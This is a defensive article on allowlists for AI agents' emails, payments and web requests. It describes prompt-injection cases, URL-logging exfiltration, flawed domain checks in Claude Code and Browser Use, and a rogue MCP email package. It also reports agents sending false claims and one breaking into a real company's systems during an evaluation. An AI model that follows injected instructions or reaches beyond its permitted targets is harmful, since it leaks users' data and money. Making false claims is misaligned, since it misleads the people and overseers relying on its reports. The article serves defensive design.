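# Allowlists for whom an AI agent may email, message, pay or fetch from

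## What outbound restrictions are for

Outbound restrictions are rules about where a computer system may send things. For AI agents, they usually take the form of an allowlist, a list of permitted destinations such as mailboxes, chat channels, bank accounts and web domains. When an agent tries to reach a destination that isn't on the list, ordinary software outside the model blocks the action or refers it to a person to decide. Firms kept lists of approved payees and permitted websites long before language models existed, but now a language model picks the destination, often with nobody watching.

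An agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as ones that send email or run code. The model only produces text. To use a tool, it writes a tool call, which gives the tool's name and arguments in an agreed format. A program around the model reads the tool call and runs the tool. In *The Framing Gap*, Rahman and Kim (2026) built a very small agent of this kind to study attacks. It can either finish its task or post data, and to post data it must write out a web address and the content to send there. The program can then check the address against an allowlist before anything leaves the machine.

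An AI office assistant at a small firm might read the invoices that suppliers email, including a monthly one from Northgate Paper, answer the suppliers' questions, pay the bills from the firm's account, and look up web pages when it needs a tax rate or a delivery date. Anyone who knows the firm's email address can send this assistant text, and the assistant can move money and information out of the firm. An attacker needs both a way in, which OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) calls a "source", and a dangerous capability, which it calls a "sink".

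### Where wrong destinations come from

An outsider can supply one through prompt injection, which is text in content the agent reads that the model follows as if it were an instruction. David C's December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it, and the model treats the line as an order. A database engine can keep commands apart from stored data because the two play different roles inside it, but a language model receives one run of text and predicts what comes next. For this reason, David C thinks nobody may ever fix the flaw completely.

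*NOMOS* (2026), a paper on turning written policies into checks on tool calls, describes a case from AgentDojo, a public benchmark of attacks on AI agents. The user asks the agent to pay a bill saved as a text file. The file contains a message, written as though from the user, with instructions to transfer money to a stranger's account and name the user's music streaming service in the description. The model made out the transfer with "Spotify Premium" in the subject line. That one call would have sent the stranger both money and private data. Sending private data to someone who should not have it is called exfiltration.

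The benchmark's message is crude, but real ones can read like office mail. OpenAI reproduces an email that outside researchers used against ChatGPT in 2025. It is a friendly follow-up about a restructuring, with plausible action items and a passage saying that the reader's assistant has full authority to look up an employee's details and submit them to a compliance service. In tests where the user asked the assistant to go through the day's email, the attack worked half the time.

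The model can also get a destination wrong with no attacker involved. Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes four Claude models in the AI Village, a long-running experiment in which agents with their own computers pursue open-ended goals. Over two weeks they tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists. They had invented most of the addresses, and only a few dozen messages reached a person. AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap* describes an earlier episode in which OpenAI's o3 made up a 93-person mailing list and the agents searched for it for four days. Some of them finally built substitutes from whatever addresses they had, including those of the help desk and three event venues. Using the wrong real address may be the more worrying failure, since that address belongs to somebody, whereas mail to an invented one usually bounces.

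People misdirect mail as well. Osterman Research's *Misdirected communications* (2025) puts misdirected email at 21% of the incidents that organisations reported to the UK's data protection regulator in the last quarter of 2024, and attributes the problem partly to mail programs that complete an address after a few letters. *Improved breach reporting by employees in final quarter of 2025*, from Guernsey's regulator, the ODPA, reports that wrong recipients are still the most common type of breach there. So a recipient check would be useful even if a person did the assistant's job.

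Outbound restrictions also guard against mistakes by the people who set the system up. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) describes tests in which Claude models had to break into a made-up company's computers. In one test, the made-up company had the same name as a real website. The prompt told the model that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner had left the connection open. In four runs, the model could not reach its simulated target, found the real company online and broke into its systems instead, reaching a database with several hundred rows of live data. A working network rule that allowed connections only to the test machines would have prevented all four break-ins, whatever the model believed about its surroundings.

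### Taking it back

Sending to the wrong destination matters more when the firm can't undo it, and email mostly can't be undone. Microsoft lets an Outlook user recall a message only if sender and recipient have work or school accounts in the same organisation and the recipient has not opened it yet. Mail from a personal Outlook.com account can't be recalled once sent, and the "undo send" option there only delays sending by up to 30 seconds. Microsoft's *Introducing cross-tenant message recall in Exchange Online* (2026) announced recall across organisations, with rollout from mid-August. Petri's *Exchange Online to Add Cross-Tenant Message Recall with Admin-Controlled Trust* explains that this works only where the recipient's administrator has approved the sender's organisation beforehand, which an attacker is unlikely to have done.

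Banks and card networks can sometimes reverse a payment, but nobody can simply reverse a blockchain transfer. In February 2026 a crypto trading agent called Lobstar Wilde sent its entire holding of one token to a social media user who had asked for a small donation. The holding was worth $441,000, according to *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor.

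Data is even harder to get back, because whoever receives it has a copy. In another of the incidents Anthropic reported, a model published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The registry's security systems removed it after about an hour, but fifteen real systems had already downloaded and run it, and one of them leaked its company's credentials to the model.

### Why the check reads only the destination

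The check therefore has to come before the action. OpenAI says that filters that scan incoming content, such as invoices, for hidden instructions usually miss fully developed attacks, because recognising one is as hard as recognising a lie, often without the context that would expose it.

Relying on the model to refuse can fail. Rahman and Kim gave gpt-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, a fake secret and a policy that allowed it to be sent to only one trusted host. The model read web pages that tried to extract the secret. It ignored all ten kinds of overtly worded attack, but when a page presented the same leak as a routine technical field, the model complied in every trial of the two strongest wordings.

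One could also search the outgoing data for the secret. Rahman and Kim tried that too, but the filter failed when the model wrote the secret in disguised form. They extended the filter to undo several disguises, but a disguise they had not planned for got past it every time.

Each of these checks has to recognise something whose appearance the attacker controls, whereas an allowlist only has to recognise Northgate Paper. The attacker can reword the message or scramble the stolen data, but their own server is still not on the list. *NOMOS* describes an injected instruction that led the agent to attempt a transfer of zero dollars with the user's scheduled payments written into the subject line. A check on the amount would have allowed it. The gate blocked the transfer because the recipient was unknown, without reading the subject line.

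Rahman and Kim's models are old by now, and their agent took only a single step. The allowlist's score of zero successful attacks follows from its definition, as they acknowledge. One filter, a separate model whose only job was to spot injected instructions, flagged every reworded attack in their test, though its prompt described exactly what to look for. The case for an allowlist therefore rests more on the argument than on the percentages, and the argument holds only where the legitimate destinations form a closed set. Where they don't, the list blocks legitimate work. Rahman and Kim did not measure how often the destinations form a closed set.

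Narrow jobs meet the condition easily. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) gives the example of an agent that copies customer records into Salesforce, a sales database, and needs to reach only two domains. The office assistant is in between. Its suppliers do change, though slowly, and the list will block payment of the first invoice from a new one until somebody approves the payee.

David C passes on a stricter rule from a discussion between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges drop to those of that party. Applied literally, this would stop the office assistant from paying anyone after it opened a stranger's email, which is safe but defeats the purpose of having the assistant. With an allowlist, the assistant keeps its tools, and a successful injection can direct them only to destinations the firm has already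 approved. Employers treat human staff similarly. OpenAI compares the agent to a customer service worker who hands out refunds. The company expects that customers will sometimes fool the worker, and its systems cap the refunds regardless.

### Fetching a page also sends data

An AI agent can leak private data even by looking up a web page, because its software sends the full URL to the server, and servers commonly log the URLs that visitors request. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes how an attacker can exploit this. The attacker uses injected text to get the model to request an address on the attacker's site, with a private detail such as an email address or a document title written into the URL. Once the agent's software makes the request, the attacker can read the detail in the server's log. This works even if the page doesn't exist.

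The user may not see any of this, because the request can happen in the background, for instance when the software loads an image or prepares a link preview. Some products allow the agent to be limited to requests that only retrieve pages, but this doesn't help much, since the URL of such a request can still carry data. An assistant with no email or payment tool could still leak the firm's bank balance through its web look-ups, so these need a list of allowed destinations as much as payments do.

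### The parts of an entry

A usable entry on a list has four parts: who acts, by which channel, to which destination, and under which conditions. The settings in OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, a guide to its coding agent Codex, show all four. The administrator sets access for one environment at a time (who), switches on internet access (channel), names the permitted domains (destination), and may restrict the kinds of request (conditions). For the office assistant, a first set of entries might look like this:

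| Who acts | Channel | Destination | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office assistant | Email | Northgate Paper's billing address | Only in reply to a message from that address |
| Office assistant | Bank transfer | Northgate Paper's account on file | Only against an open invoice, up to a monthly ceiling |
| Office assistant | Web look-up | The tax authority's website | Page retrieval only |

Leaving out a column widens the permission. Without the first, every other agent in the firm may also pay Northgate. Without the second, the assistant may also send email to a domain that someone approved for looking up tax rates.

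Restrictions can also depend on the user's task. *Environment Steering* (2026) includes one sample rule that allows email only to the recipient named in the user's original task, and another that blocks all money transfers when the task authorises none. Under rules like these, an assistant asked to summarise this month's invoices could not pay any of them.

### What a list does not check

An allowlist restricts where an agent can send things but doesn't check whether it is sending the right thing. Lobstar Wilde sent tokens to the recipient it intended, but it sent the wrong amount. Sikder (2026), in *AI Crypto Bot "Accidentally" Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet*, reports that the agent sent 1,000 times as many tokens as it meant to, and puts their value at the time closer to $250,000. If the stranger who received them had been an approved payee, an allowlist would have let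 the transfer through. A ceiling like the one in the table limits the size of such an error, but a wrong amount below the ceiling still goes through.

Restrictions on recipients also don't catch bad content. Most of the AI Village emails that arrived contained false claims, according to Tekofsky. One charity, Heifer International, had turned down the agents' benefits-screening tool, and the agents then told other charities that Heifer had validated it. In June 2025 Anthropic described a Claude model, nicknamed Claudius, that ran a small shop and for a time told customers to pay into a Venmo account it had hallucinated. Those customers were all appropriate recipients for Claudius's messages. *NOMOS* acknowledges that the subject-line trick also works when the transfer goes to a payee already in the account's history.

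So the office assistant can follow its allowlist and still pay Northgate twice or send it another supplier's price list. If Northgate bills for forty boxes but delivers thirty, the allowlist permits the overpayment because the account is approved, so someone still has to compare the invoice with the delivery note.

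## How an address is compared with the list, and how lookalikes get through

The office assistant's software checks the address in a tool call against the list in four steps. It parses the address, which means splitting it into parts and picking out the part to compare. It puts that part into a standard form, so that a stray capital letter doesn't stop Northgate Paper's address from matching. It compares the result with the entries on the list. Then it decides, and it should allow the action only if an entry matches. An address that the software can't parse should count as no match.

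### Four kinds of address

Suppose the assistant wants to open https://Invoices.Northgate.example/2026/09?id=17. A domain list covers only the host, Invoices.Northgate.example, which identifies the server. The part after it tells that server which page to return. The internet's naming system ignores capitals, so the software changes the host to lower case. It also removes a full stop at the end, which is legal but rare, and converts letters outside the basic Latin alphabet to the plain code that the naming system uses for them. The result is invoices.northgate.example, whether or not the model typed capitals or a final full stop.

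An email address splits at the @ sign into a mailbox and a domain. The checker compares the domain as it would a host. The mailbox is harder to compare because each mail provider sets its own rules. Gmail ignores full stops in the mailbox name, so jo.smith and josmith reach the same person there, but at another provider they may be two people. If a checker applied Gmail's rule everywhere, approving one would also approve the other. It's safer to ignore only differences in capitalization, even though this will sometimes block a harmless variant.

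An IBAN, the international format for bank account numbers, has a two-letter country code, two check digits, and then the domestic bank and account numbers. The standard form has capitals and no spaces. To test the check digits, the software moves the first four characters to the end, turns each letter into a number (A becomes 10, B becomes 11, up to 35 for Z) and divides the result by 97. A valid IBAN leaves a remainder of 1. For example, GB82 WEST 1234 5698 7654 32, a made-up British IBAN often used as an example, becomes 3214282912345698765432161182, which leaves 1. If the model writes 33 at the end instead of 32, the remainder is 28, and the software can reject the number without looking at any list.

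The IBAN check-digit test catches any one wrong digit and any swap of two different neighbouring digits. An IBAN that a model has made up will pass about once in 97 tries. The test doesn't stop a thief, whose own account has valid check digits, and it doesn't show whose account it is, which is why some banks also compare the payee's name. A payee list that compares the whole IBAN would catch a typing error anyway, so the check digits matter most when somebody adds a new payee and there is nothing yet to compare with.

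A wallet address on Ethereum, a public blockchain, is 0x followed by 40 hexadecimal digits (0 to 9 and a to f). Wallet software often capitalises some of the letters in a pattern calculated from the address, so that a mistyped digit usually breaks the pattern. A checker should therefore test the capitals before converting the address to lower case to compare it with the list. *Blockchain Address Poisoning* (Tsuchiya, Dong and colleagues, 2025) found 681 transfers by 501 users that had apparently gone to mistyped addresses, at a cost of $5.5 million.

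An Ethereum wallet address also works on similar networks, such as Binance Smart Chain, but a supplier who collects payments on one network may not be able to collect them on another. An entry should therefore name the network. *Lost in Blockchain Address Misuse*, a study of mistakes people make with addresses across platforms, links such mistakes on Ethereum and Binance Smart Chain to losses of more than $574.8 million.

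### Matching rules

The firm wants the assistant to reach northgate.example and any other site that Northgate runs under that name. The firm could apply the entry in five ways. Exact matching accepts only the host northgate.example. Subdomain matching also accepts any host ending in `.northgate.example`. Wildcard matching uses the entry `*.northgate.example`, where the star stands for any name. Prefix matching accepts whatever starts with northgate.example, and substring matching accepts whatever contains it. In the table, these last two check everything after "https://", as they often do in hastily written code.

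| Requested address | Northgate's? | Exact | Subdomain | Wildcard | Prefix | Substring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| northgate.example | Yes | Allowed, correct | Allowed, correct | Blocked, wrong | Allowed, correct | Allowed, correct |
| invoices.northgate.example | Yes | Blocked, wrong | Allowed, correct | Allowed, correct | Blocked, wrong | Allowed, correct |
| northgate.example.outsider.test | No | Blocked, correct | Blocked, correct | Blocked, correct | Allowed, wrong | Allowed, wrong |
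| mynorthgate.example | No | Blocked, correct | Blocked, correct | Blocked, correct | Blocked, correct | Allowed, wrong |
| outsider.test/northgate.example | No | Blocked, correct | Blocked, correct | Blocked, correct | Blocked, correct | Allowed, wrong |
| nortgate.example | No | Blocked, correct | Blocked, correct | Blocked, correct | Blocked, correct | Blocked, correct |
| northgate-billing.example | No | Blocked, correct | Blocked, correct | Blocked, correct | Blocked, correct | Blocked, correct |

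Exact and wildcard matching each fail in one way, by blocking a legitimate site. Someone will notice and add a second entry. Failures in prefix and substring matching are worse because they let an outsider in and nobody gets an error message.

The prefix test fails because it checks the start of a domain name, while the end shows who owns the site. The part that somebody has to register, such as outsider.test, is called the registrable domain. Whoever registers it can put any name in front of it without asking anyone, so the owner of outsider.test can create northgate.example.outsider.test.

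Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code kept a list of trusted domains, such as docs.python.org, from which it could fetch pages without asking the user. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-24052 Detail*, an entry published in February 2026 in the US government's database of software flaws, the code tested addresses with startsWith(), a function that checks only whether one piece of text begins with another. An attacker could have registered a domain and used it to create an address that began with modelcontextprotocol.io, another trusted site, but led to the attacker's server. Claude Code would have contacted that server automatically, and the request could have carried private data. GitHub rated the flaw's severity 7.1 out of 10, which counts as high, and Anthropic fixed it in version 1.0.111. The entry mentions no actual attack.

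Substring matching has the same weakness in more places, since an outsider can write Northgate's name anywhere in an address. *Comprehensive List of User Deception Techniques in Emails* (2026) describes links that put the trusted site's full address after the attacker's own domain, behind a label suggesting that the link redirects there. The label is meant to fool a human reader, and a substring test would accept the link without it.

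Subdomain matching gets every row right, but it is easy to implement incorrectly. If the code checks only that the host ends in northgate.example, without the full stop in front, it also accepts mynorthgate.example, which anybody could register. Subdomain matching also assumes that Northgate controls every name under its domain. This assumption fails for cloud hosts, where any customer can get a name that matches a wildcard such as `*.amazonaws.com`, as PromptArmor's *What domains should I add to my allowlist?* (2026) points out.

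Some products take `*.northgate.example` to include northgate.example itself and others don't, so moving an unchanged list from one product to another can change whether that site is allowed. Shortening the entry to "northgate" would also let in the lookalike northgate-billing.example under either prefix or substring matching.

Exact matching is the right default, and subdomain matching is reasonable for a domain whose owner controls everything beneath it. The other two are hard to justify.

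### The checker and the browser must read the same address

A correct rule still fails if the checker applies it to the wrong part of the address. A URL can include a user name, and even a password, before the host, separated from it by an @ sign. This form is rarely used on the web now, but browsers still accept it. Browser Use, an open-source library that lets agents operate a web browser, had a setting called allowed_domains that was meant to limit which sites the agent could visit. GitLab's *CVE-2025-47241* (2025) describes how an attacker could bypass it by putting an approved domain in the user-name position. The checker mistook the approved domain for the host, while the browser connected to the real host after the @ sign.

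Researchers at ARIMLABS.AI found the flaw by reading the source code. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-47241* (2025), the notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists versions before 0.1.45 as affected and gives the flaw a medium score of 4.0. That score seems low for an agent, because once a prompt injection has fooled the model, the domain list may be the only thing that stops data from leaking.

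Besides user names, backslashes, stray spaces and unusual ways of writing a number can also make two programs read the same URL differently. Developers would never catch every oddity by handling them one at a time. A better design parses the URL once, checks the host, builds a clean URL from the checked parts, and gives the browser that URL instead of the model's original text. If the two programs must parse separately, they should at least use the same library, and the checker should refuse any URL that contains a user name, since the office assistant doesn't need one.

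An email's recipient field often contains a display name as well as an address, as in "Northgate Paper Accounts" followed by billing@northgate.example in angle brackets. Anyone can write anything in the display name, including somebody else's email address. A checker that searches the whole field for an approved address may find one in the name while the mail goes to the address in the brackets. The checker has to ignore the name and check the address that the mail server will use.

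### Lookalikes

A lookalike address is made to be mistaken for a trusted one. With domain names, the simplest method is typosquatting, which means registering a misspelling of a trusted name. *ClaimMirage* (2026), a study of how language models judge domain names, gives the example of exampel.test, which imitates a fictional ExampleCorp. Another method is combosquatting, which adds a word to the brand, as in the paper's example-login.test. A homograph attack replaces letters with ones that look the same or nearly the same, such as a Cyrillic letter in place of a Latin one. Domain names can contain letters from most of the world's alphabets, so someone could register a version of Northgate's name that looks identical to the real one on the screen.

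An exact comparison rejects all of these lookalikes. The misspelt name and the name with an added word are different strings from the one on the list. The homograph may look identical to a person, but its Cyrillic letter has a different code from the Latin one, and when the software converts the name for the internet's naming system, the result begins with "xn--" and doesn't match northgate.example. The comparison would fail only if the software changed names too much when putting them in standard form, for example by replacing every letter with the Latin letter it resembles. It would then turn the attacker's domain into Northgate's and approve it.

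Lookalikes also appear in payments. On public blockchains, anyone can issue a token and give it almost any name. Tsuchiya and colleagues found 5,838 counterfeit tokens on Ethereum in one part of their data. Of these, 1,922 used the exact symbol of USDT or USDC, two tokens that track the dollar, and at least 740 more used variants, such as ones with a Cyrillic S or T. A payment rule that approves "USDT" by its symbol would accept counterfeits that use that exact symbol. The rule should identify the token by the address of the program that issues it.

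Kodathala (2026), in *aiAuthZ*, tested an exact payee list against a lookalike account in the banking part of AgentDojo. The attacker's account resembled a real payee's but was not on the list. Two current models, Fable 5 and Gemini 3 Flash, each faced 20 combinations of a user's task and an attack. Between them they made seven tool calls that served the attacker, and Kodathala's gateway blocked all seven. This is weaker evidence for the list than it sounds. Two of the calls were password changes, which have no payee to compare, so the list can account for at most five of the blocks. The attacks also never reached their goal in the trials run without a defence. Still, the gateway blocked every call to the lookalike account, as the argument predicts.

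Lookalikes are therefore dangerous when matching is loose, as the table shows, when people or agents copy addresses from transaction history, and when somebody adds a lookalike to the list.

### Address poisoning

Wallet addresses are too long to remember, so people copy them, often from their own past transactions. Most wallet apps have shown only the first and last few digits, so an attacker who gets a lookalike address into someone's history has a decent chance that the person will copy it by mistake. This trick is called address poisoning, and Tsuchiya and colleagues published a study of it at the USENIX Security conference in 2025.

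Every transfer on these blockchains is public, so the attacker's program can detect that a firm has just paid Northgate's wallet. It then makes a new wallet whose address starts and ends with the same digits as Northgate's. Software calculates a wallet's address from a random secret key, so the program tries keys until one produces a suitable address.

Next the attacker has to get the lookalike into the firm's history. The attacker can send the firm a tiny sum from the lookalike wallet. Popular tokens also let anyone record a transfer of zero tokens from someone else's wallet, so the attacker can add a payment to the lookalike that the firm never made. The attacker can also issue a counterfeit token and record a transfer of it for the same amount as the real payment.

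The researchers scanned Ethereum and Binance Smart Chain from July 2022 to June 2024. For each payment in the main dollar-tracking tokens, they searched roughly the next 20 minutes for transfers involving the payer and an address resembling the real recipient's. An address counted as a lookalike if at least the first three and last four digits matched. They recorded a theft only if the victim later sent genuine tokens to the lookalike and a poisoning transfer had occurred between the two payments.

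| | Ethereum | Binance Smart Chain |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning transfers | 17.4 million | 252.7 million |
| Targeted addresses | 1.3 million | 16.1 million |
| Lookalike addresses | 6.5 million | 43.6 million |
| Successful thefts | 1,738 | 4,895 |
| Losses | $79.3 million | $4.5 million |

On Ethereum, about one poisoning transfer in 10,000 led to a theft. The attacks could still be profitable because a poisoning transfer costs about a dollar on Ethereum and about a cent on the other network, while the largest single theft brought in $20 million. Most of the larger groups of attackers made a profit. In 79% of the successful attacks on Ethereum, several lookalike addresses were competing for the same victim. The one that succeeded tended to resemble the real address most closely or arrive first.

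The counts look reliable. On another team's labelled data, the researchers' detector found 5,681 lookalikes, missed 164 and raised no false alarms. The researchers also checked the 30 largest thefts on each network by hand. If anything, the loss figures are too low, because the scan covered only a few tokens. It left out the best-known case, in May 2024, when someone sent a lookalike address about $70 million in a token that tracks bitcoin.

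Dau, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Address Poisoning on Ethereum*, reconstruct that case. The victim first sent a small amount to the right address, possibly as a test. Within minutes the attacker had planted an address with the same first four and last six characters, and about an hour later the victim sent the fortune to it. Testing with a small sum is what careful people do, and here it seems to have given the attacker the opening. (The thief later returned the money, according to a news report that Tsuchiya and colleagues cite.)

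Dau and colleagues count 4,209 mistaken transfers on Ethereum between November 2022 and May 2025, worth about $166 million. Their total is larger partly because they cover a longer period and a hundred tokens, along with Ethereum's own currency. They also require only three matching digits at each end of the address. When Tsuchiya and colleagues tried that threshold on a sample, it turned up one extra case, which was a false alarm. The higher figure may therefore include a few coincidental matches, though probably not many.

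Address poisoning has spread to Bitcoin too, where people reuse addresses much less. Lopp, in *Bitcoin Address Poisoning Attacks*, searched the whole chain for simple transactions between two addresses with the same first four and last four characters. He found just under 48,000 over about 18 months, the first in July 2023. The count includes every attempt that fits the pattern, whether or not anyone fell for it.

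#### What a full comparison adds

To make a lookalike that matches d digits of a particular address, an attacker needs about 16^d tries, so each extra digit makes the search 16 times longer. Tsuchiya and colleagues measured about 516 million tries a second on a single graphics card. At that rate, matching ten digits, as in the $70 million case, takes a little over half an hour on average, and matching all 40 would take far longer than the age of the universe. Comparing the full address therefore stops lookalikes, while comparing only the digits shown on the screen gives almost no protection.

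Attackers can't do this with IBANs, because banks issue the account numbers. A thief may get an account whose number happens to resemble Northgate's, but can't try half a billion numbers a second to find one.

For the office assistant, the risk begins with an instruction like "pay Northgate the same way as last month". The assistant searches the payment history, finds two addresses that begin and end alike, and may choose the more recent one, which is the lookalike. A payee list that contains only Northgate's full address blocks that payment. But if the firm had built its list by importing every address it had ever paid, the import would have approved the lookalike too, because the attacker's zero-value transfer made it appear as a past payee. Trusting past payees is sensible at a bank, where only the account holder can pay money out, but not on a blockchain, where strangers can add entries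 to the history.

Some services replace a wallet's string of digits with a readable name, but Tsuchiya and colleagues note that this brings back typosquatting.

### Can the model spot a lookalike?

Exact matching matters more because current evidence gives little reason to rely on models to notice bad addresses. *MalURLBench* (January 2026) tested 12 language models on 61,845 disguised URLs that led to seven kinds of malicious website. It examined an agent's first decision, whether to accept the URL at all, and concluded that the models fail to recognise the threat. Newer models may do better.

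*ClaimMirage* found that claims written into a domain name can change a model's judgement of how dangerous the domain is. The model interprets the words in the name, which the attacker chooses. An allowlist's comparison code checks only whether two strings are equal, so adding a reassuring word to a listed name produces one that doesn't match.

Some developers give the model a rule to follow instead, for example that the links in an email should lead to the sender's own domain. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) tested such instructions on 2,000 synthetic emails, half of them phishing. The two domains matched in 98.4% of the legitimate emails, but they also matched in 73 phishing emails, where the attacker had registered one domain and used it for both the sender and the link. Those emails satisfied the rule. The rule also raised many more false alarms on a separate set of legitimate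 emails that linked to other domains, as a supplier's email would if the supplier used an outside invoicing service.

The rule compares the sender's domain with the link's domain, and the attacker chose both, so better wording can't fix it. An allowlist compares the domain the attacker chose with domains the firm chose earlier. Mail that seems to come from colleagues may be even harder for a model to judge. The benchmark *AgentPhishing* (October 2026) tests email agents against an attacker who adapts and sends scam mail that appears to come from inside the organization.

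### Adding the wrong entry

Exact matching allows every address on the list, including any added by mistake. If someone at the firm gets an email about a new billing system and approves northgate-billing.example, the check will let the assistant write to the impostor from then on. Nothing will look wrong, since the address does match the list. The same can happen when an agent is allowed to propose its own entries, because it will often take the address from the email it has just read, and the attacker may have written that email.

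When someone is asked to approve a new entry, the software should show them all 40 digits of a wallet address, the registrable domain on its own (plus its "xn--" form if the name contains non-ASCII letters), or an email address without the display name. If the screen shortens a wallet address to its first and last four digits, the person could approve a lookalike, which would then pass the exact comparison.

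Loose matching is still useful for warning people when a proposed new destination is nearly the same as an existing entry. Tsuchiya and colleagues similarly suggest that wallet software could ask for confirmation before sending money to a lookalike. False alarms would be very rare. If a firm pays r different wallet addresses, the chance that any two of them match by accident in the first three and last four digits is about 1 − e^(−r²/(2·16^7)). That is roughly one in 13,000 for 200 addresses, and it reaches a half only above 19,000 addresses.

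The warning is less conclusive for domains, because companies do register names like northgate-billing.example for themselves. The software can flag the resemblance, but it can't determine whether Northgate owns the new name. Someone has to ask Northgate, using a phone number that didn't come from the email.

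## Recipient lists for email and messaging

An exact comparison protects the firm only if the software compares every address that will receive the message. This is hard with email because the "To" line often omits some recipients.

### From the tool call to the mailbox

Northgate Paper asks whether the firm received its September invoice, and the office assistant writes back. The reply goes through five steps:

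1. The model writes a tool call that names the recipients and gives the subject and text.
2. The firm's own program reads the call. Many developers put a function here, known as a send wrapper, that every outgoing message has to pass through.
3. The wrapper gives the message to an email tool, often a package that somebody outside the firm wrote.
4. The tool passes it to a sending service, such as Amazon SES, which delivers mail on behalf of other programs.
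5. The sending service contacts Northgate's mail server, which puts the message in one or more mailboxes.

The firm can check recipients in the wrapper, at the sending service, or in both places. The wrapper has more context because it can look up the email the assistant is answering, and it can also hold a message until a person approves it. The sending service has little information about the task, but it checks the message later, so it catches recipients the tool added on the way. Neither check covers what Northgate's server does afterwards.

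The two servers communicate using SMTP, the standard protocol for passing on mail. The sending server first transmits the delivery addresses, called the envelope, and then the message with its visible To and Cc lines. Mail is delivered to the addresses in the envelope, and the To line is only text for the reader. A blind copy (Bcc) stays hidden because its address is in the envelope but not in the visible lines.

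A program that sends a ready-made message can name one recipient in the message and deliver it to another. An older function that Cloudflare's *Email Sending Workers API* still documents takes the delivery address as one argument and the finished message, with its own To line, as another. A checker that read only the finished message could approve it because the To line names an allowed recipient, even though the mail would go to someone else.

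### Everyone who can end up reading it

| How a reader gets added | Who receives the content | Where the firm can catch it |
|---|---|---|
| To and Cc | Everyone named | Wrapper or sending service |
| Bcc | Everyone named, unseen by the others | Wrapper or sending service, if it reads this field |
| SMTP envelope | Every delivery address, whatever the visible lines show | Sending service |
| Reply-all | Everyone on the original email | Wrapper or sending service, once software has filled in the addresses |
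| Distribution group | Every member behind one address | The firm's directory, for its own groups only |
| Automatic forwarding | Whomever the mailbox's forwarding rule names | Mailbox settings, for its own mailboxes only |
| Calendar invitation | Every attendee | Calendar tool |
| Document sharing | Everyone with access, or anyone who has the link | Document tool |

A stranger can copy other addresses into an email so that an agent using reply-all writes to all of them. The allowlist check therefore has to run after the software has produced the final list of recipients.

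A distribution group looks like a single address to the checker. If the firm's purchasing group includes an outside bookkeeper, a message to the group looks internal but also goes outside the firm. The firm can look up the members of its own groups before it approves them, but it can't look up the members of Northgate's. If it approves billing@northgate.example, Northgate decides who reads that mailbox and where its mail gets forwarded.

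Forwarding rules in the assistant's own mailbox are more dangerous, because a single rule that copies incoming mail to an outsider would leak all later messages without another call to the send tool. An assistant that answers suppliers' questions has no reason to change mailbox settings, so it shouldn't have a tool for that.

Calendar invitations and shared documents usually bypass the email check, because other services send them. An invitation's notes field can hold a whole email thread. When an agent shares a document with a named address, the checker can compare that address with the allowlist, but sharing with "anyone who has the link" gives it no address to check, so the simplest rule is to refuse that option.

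### A hidden copy of every email

In 2025, the public JavaScript registry npm hosted postmark-mcp, a package for connecting AI agents to the email service Postmark through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for giving agents tools. The package impersonated Postmark, which had nothing to do with it and whose own service was unaffected. The security company Koi, which exposed the package, found that the developer had copied Postmark's official code. The first 15 versions worked as advertised. Version 1.0.16, which ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates to September 17, added one line that sent a blind copy of every email to the developer's address.

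If the office assistant had used this package to answer Northgate, the model would have written a tool call with one recipient. A check on the To field would have passed, and so would a check on To, Cc and Bcc in the wrapper, because Bcc would still have been empty at that point. The tool would then have added the outsider to Bcc and reported success to the model, which could not see that field. A list of permitted network domains probably wouldn't have stopped the email either, since the package sent its mail through Postmark, as a legitimate tool would.

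A rule at the sending service requiring every recipient to be on the list would have blocked the message, which is the best reason to have a check there even if the wrapper works perfectly. Checking only the "To" field also fails without any tampering, because an attacker can use injected text to tell the model to fill in the Bcc field.

Nobody knows how much mail leaked. Koi guessed 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day, assuming that a fifth of the package's 1,500 weekly downloads were in use. ThaiCERT gives a total of just over 1,643 downloads before the package disappeared, which is little more than one week's downloads at that rate. The developer deleted the package from npm after Koi contacted him, but copies already installed kept working.

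### Single addresses or whole domains

An entry can approve one mailbox or every mailbox at a domain. Nylas, a company whose software lets programs send and read email, recommends domain entries as the default and says most agents in production need only one or two domains. A domain entry is reasonable for northgate.example because Northgate decides who gets a mailbox there, and the entry still works when Northgate's billing clerk leaves.

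Approving a public mail domain such as gmail.com approves everyone who has an account there, and an attacker can open one in a few minutes. If a one-person supplier uses Gmail, the firm should list that person's full address. The software can enforce this by rejecting domain-wide entries for public mail providers.

Domain entries also don't catch messages sent to the wrong person inside the domain. If the firm approves its own domain, the assistant can send the payroll file to a trainee. To find such mistakes, Nylas suggests a dry run of at least 14 days, in which the wrapper records the intended recipients but sends nothing, and somebody reads the record. But its sample code returns only the To addresses, so the record would omit a wrong person in Cc.

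Another guide by Nylas, on prompt injection, has a similar error. It tells developers to reject any To, Cc or Bcc address that isn't approved, but its sample code checks only the To addresses, so an agent using that code could still send to unapproved Cc and Bcc addresses. The guide also estimates fewer than 20 addresses for most internal agents, without giving data. If that's about right, a small firm can manage a list of full addresses.

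### Amazon, Cloudflare and AgentMail

Amazon SES can check recipients as part of a program's permissions. AWS's *Identity and access management in Amazon SES* has a sample policy that allows a send only if every To, Cc and Bcc address matches `*@example.com`, so one outside address blocks the whole message. Like the full stop in subdomain matching, the @ keeps the pattern from matching other domains that end in the same text, such as `notexample.com`. The comparison is case-sensitive, so Billing@Northgate.example doesn't match a lower-case entry. This can block a legitimate email but doesn't allow mail to unlisted addresses.

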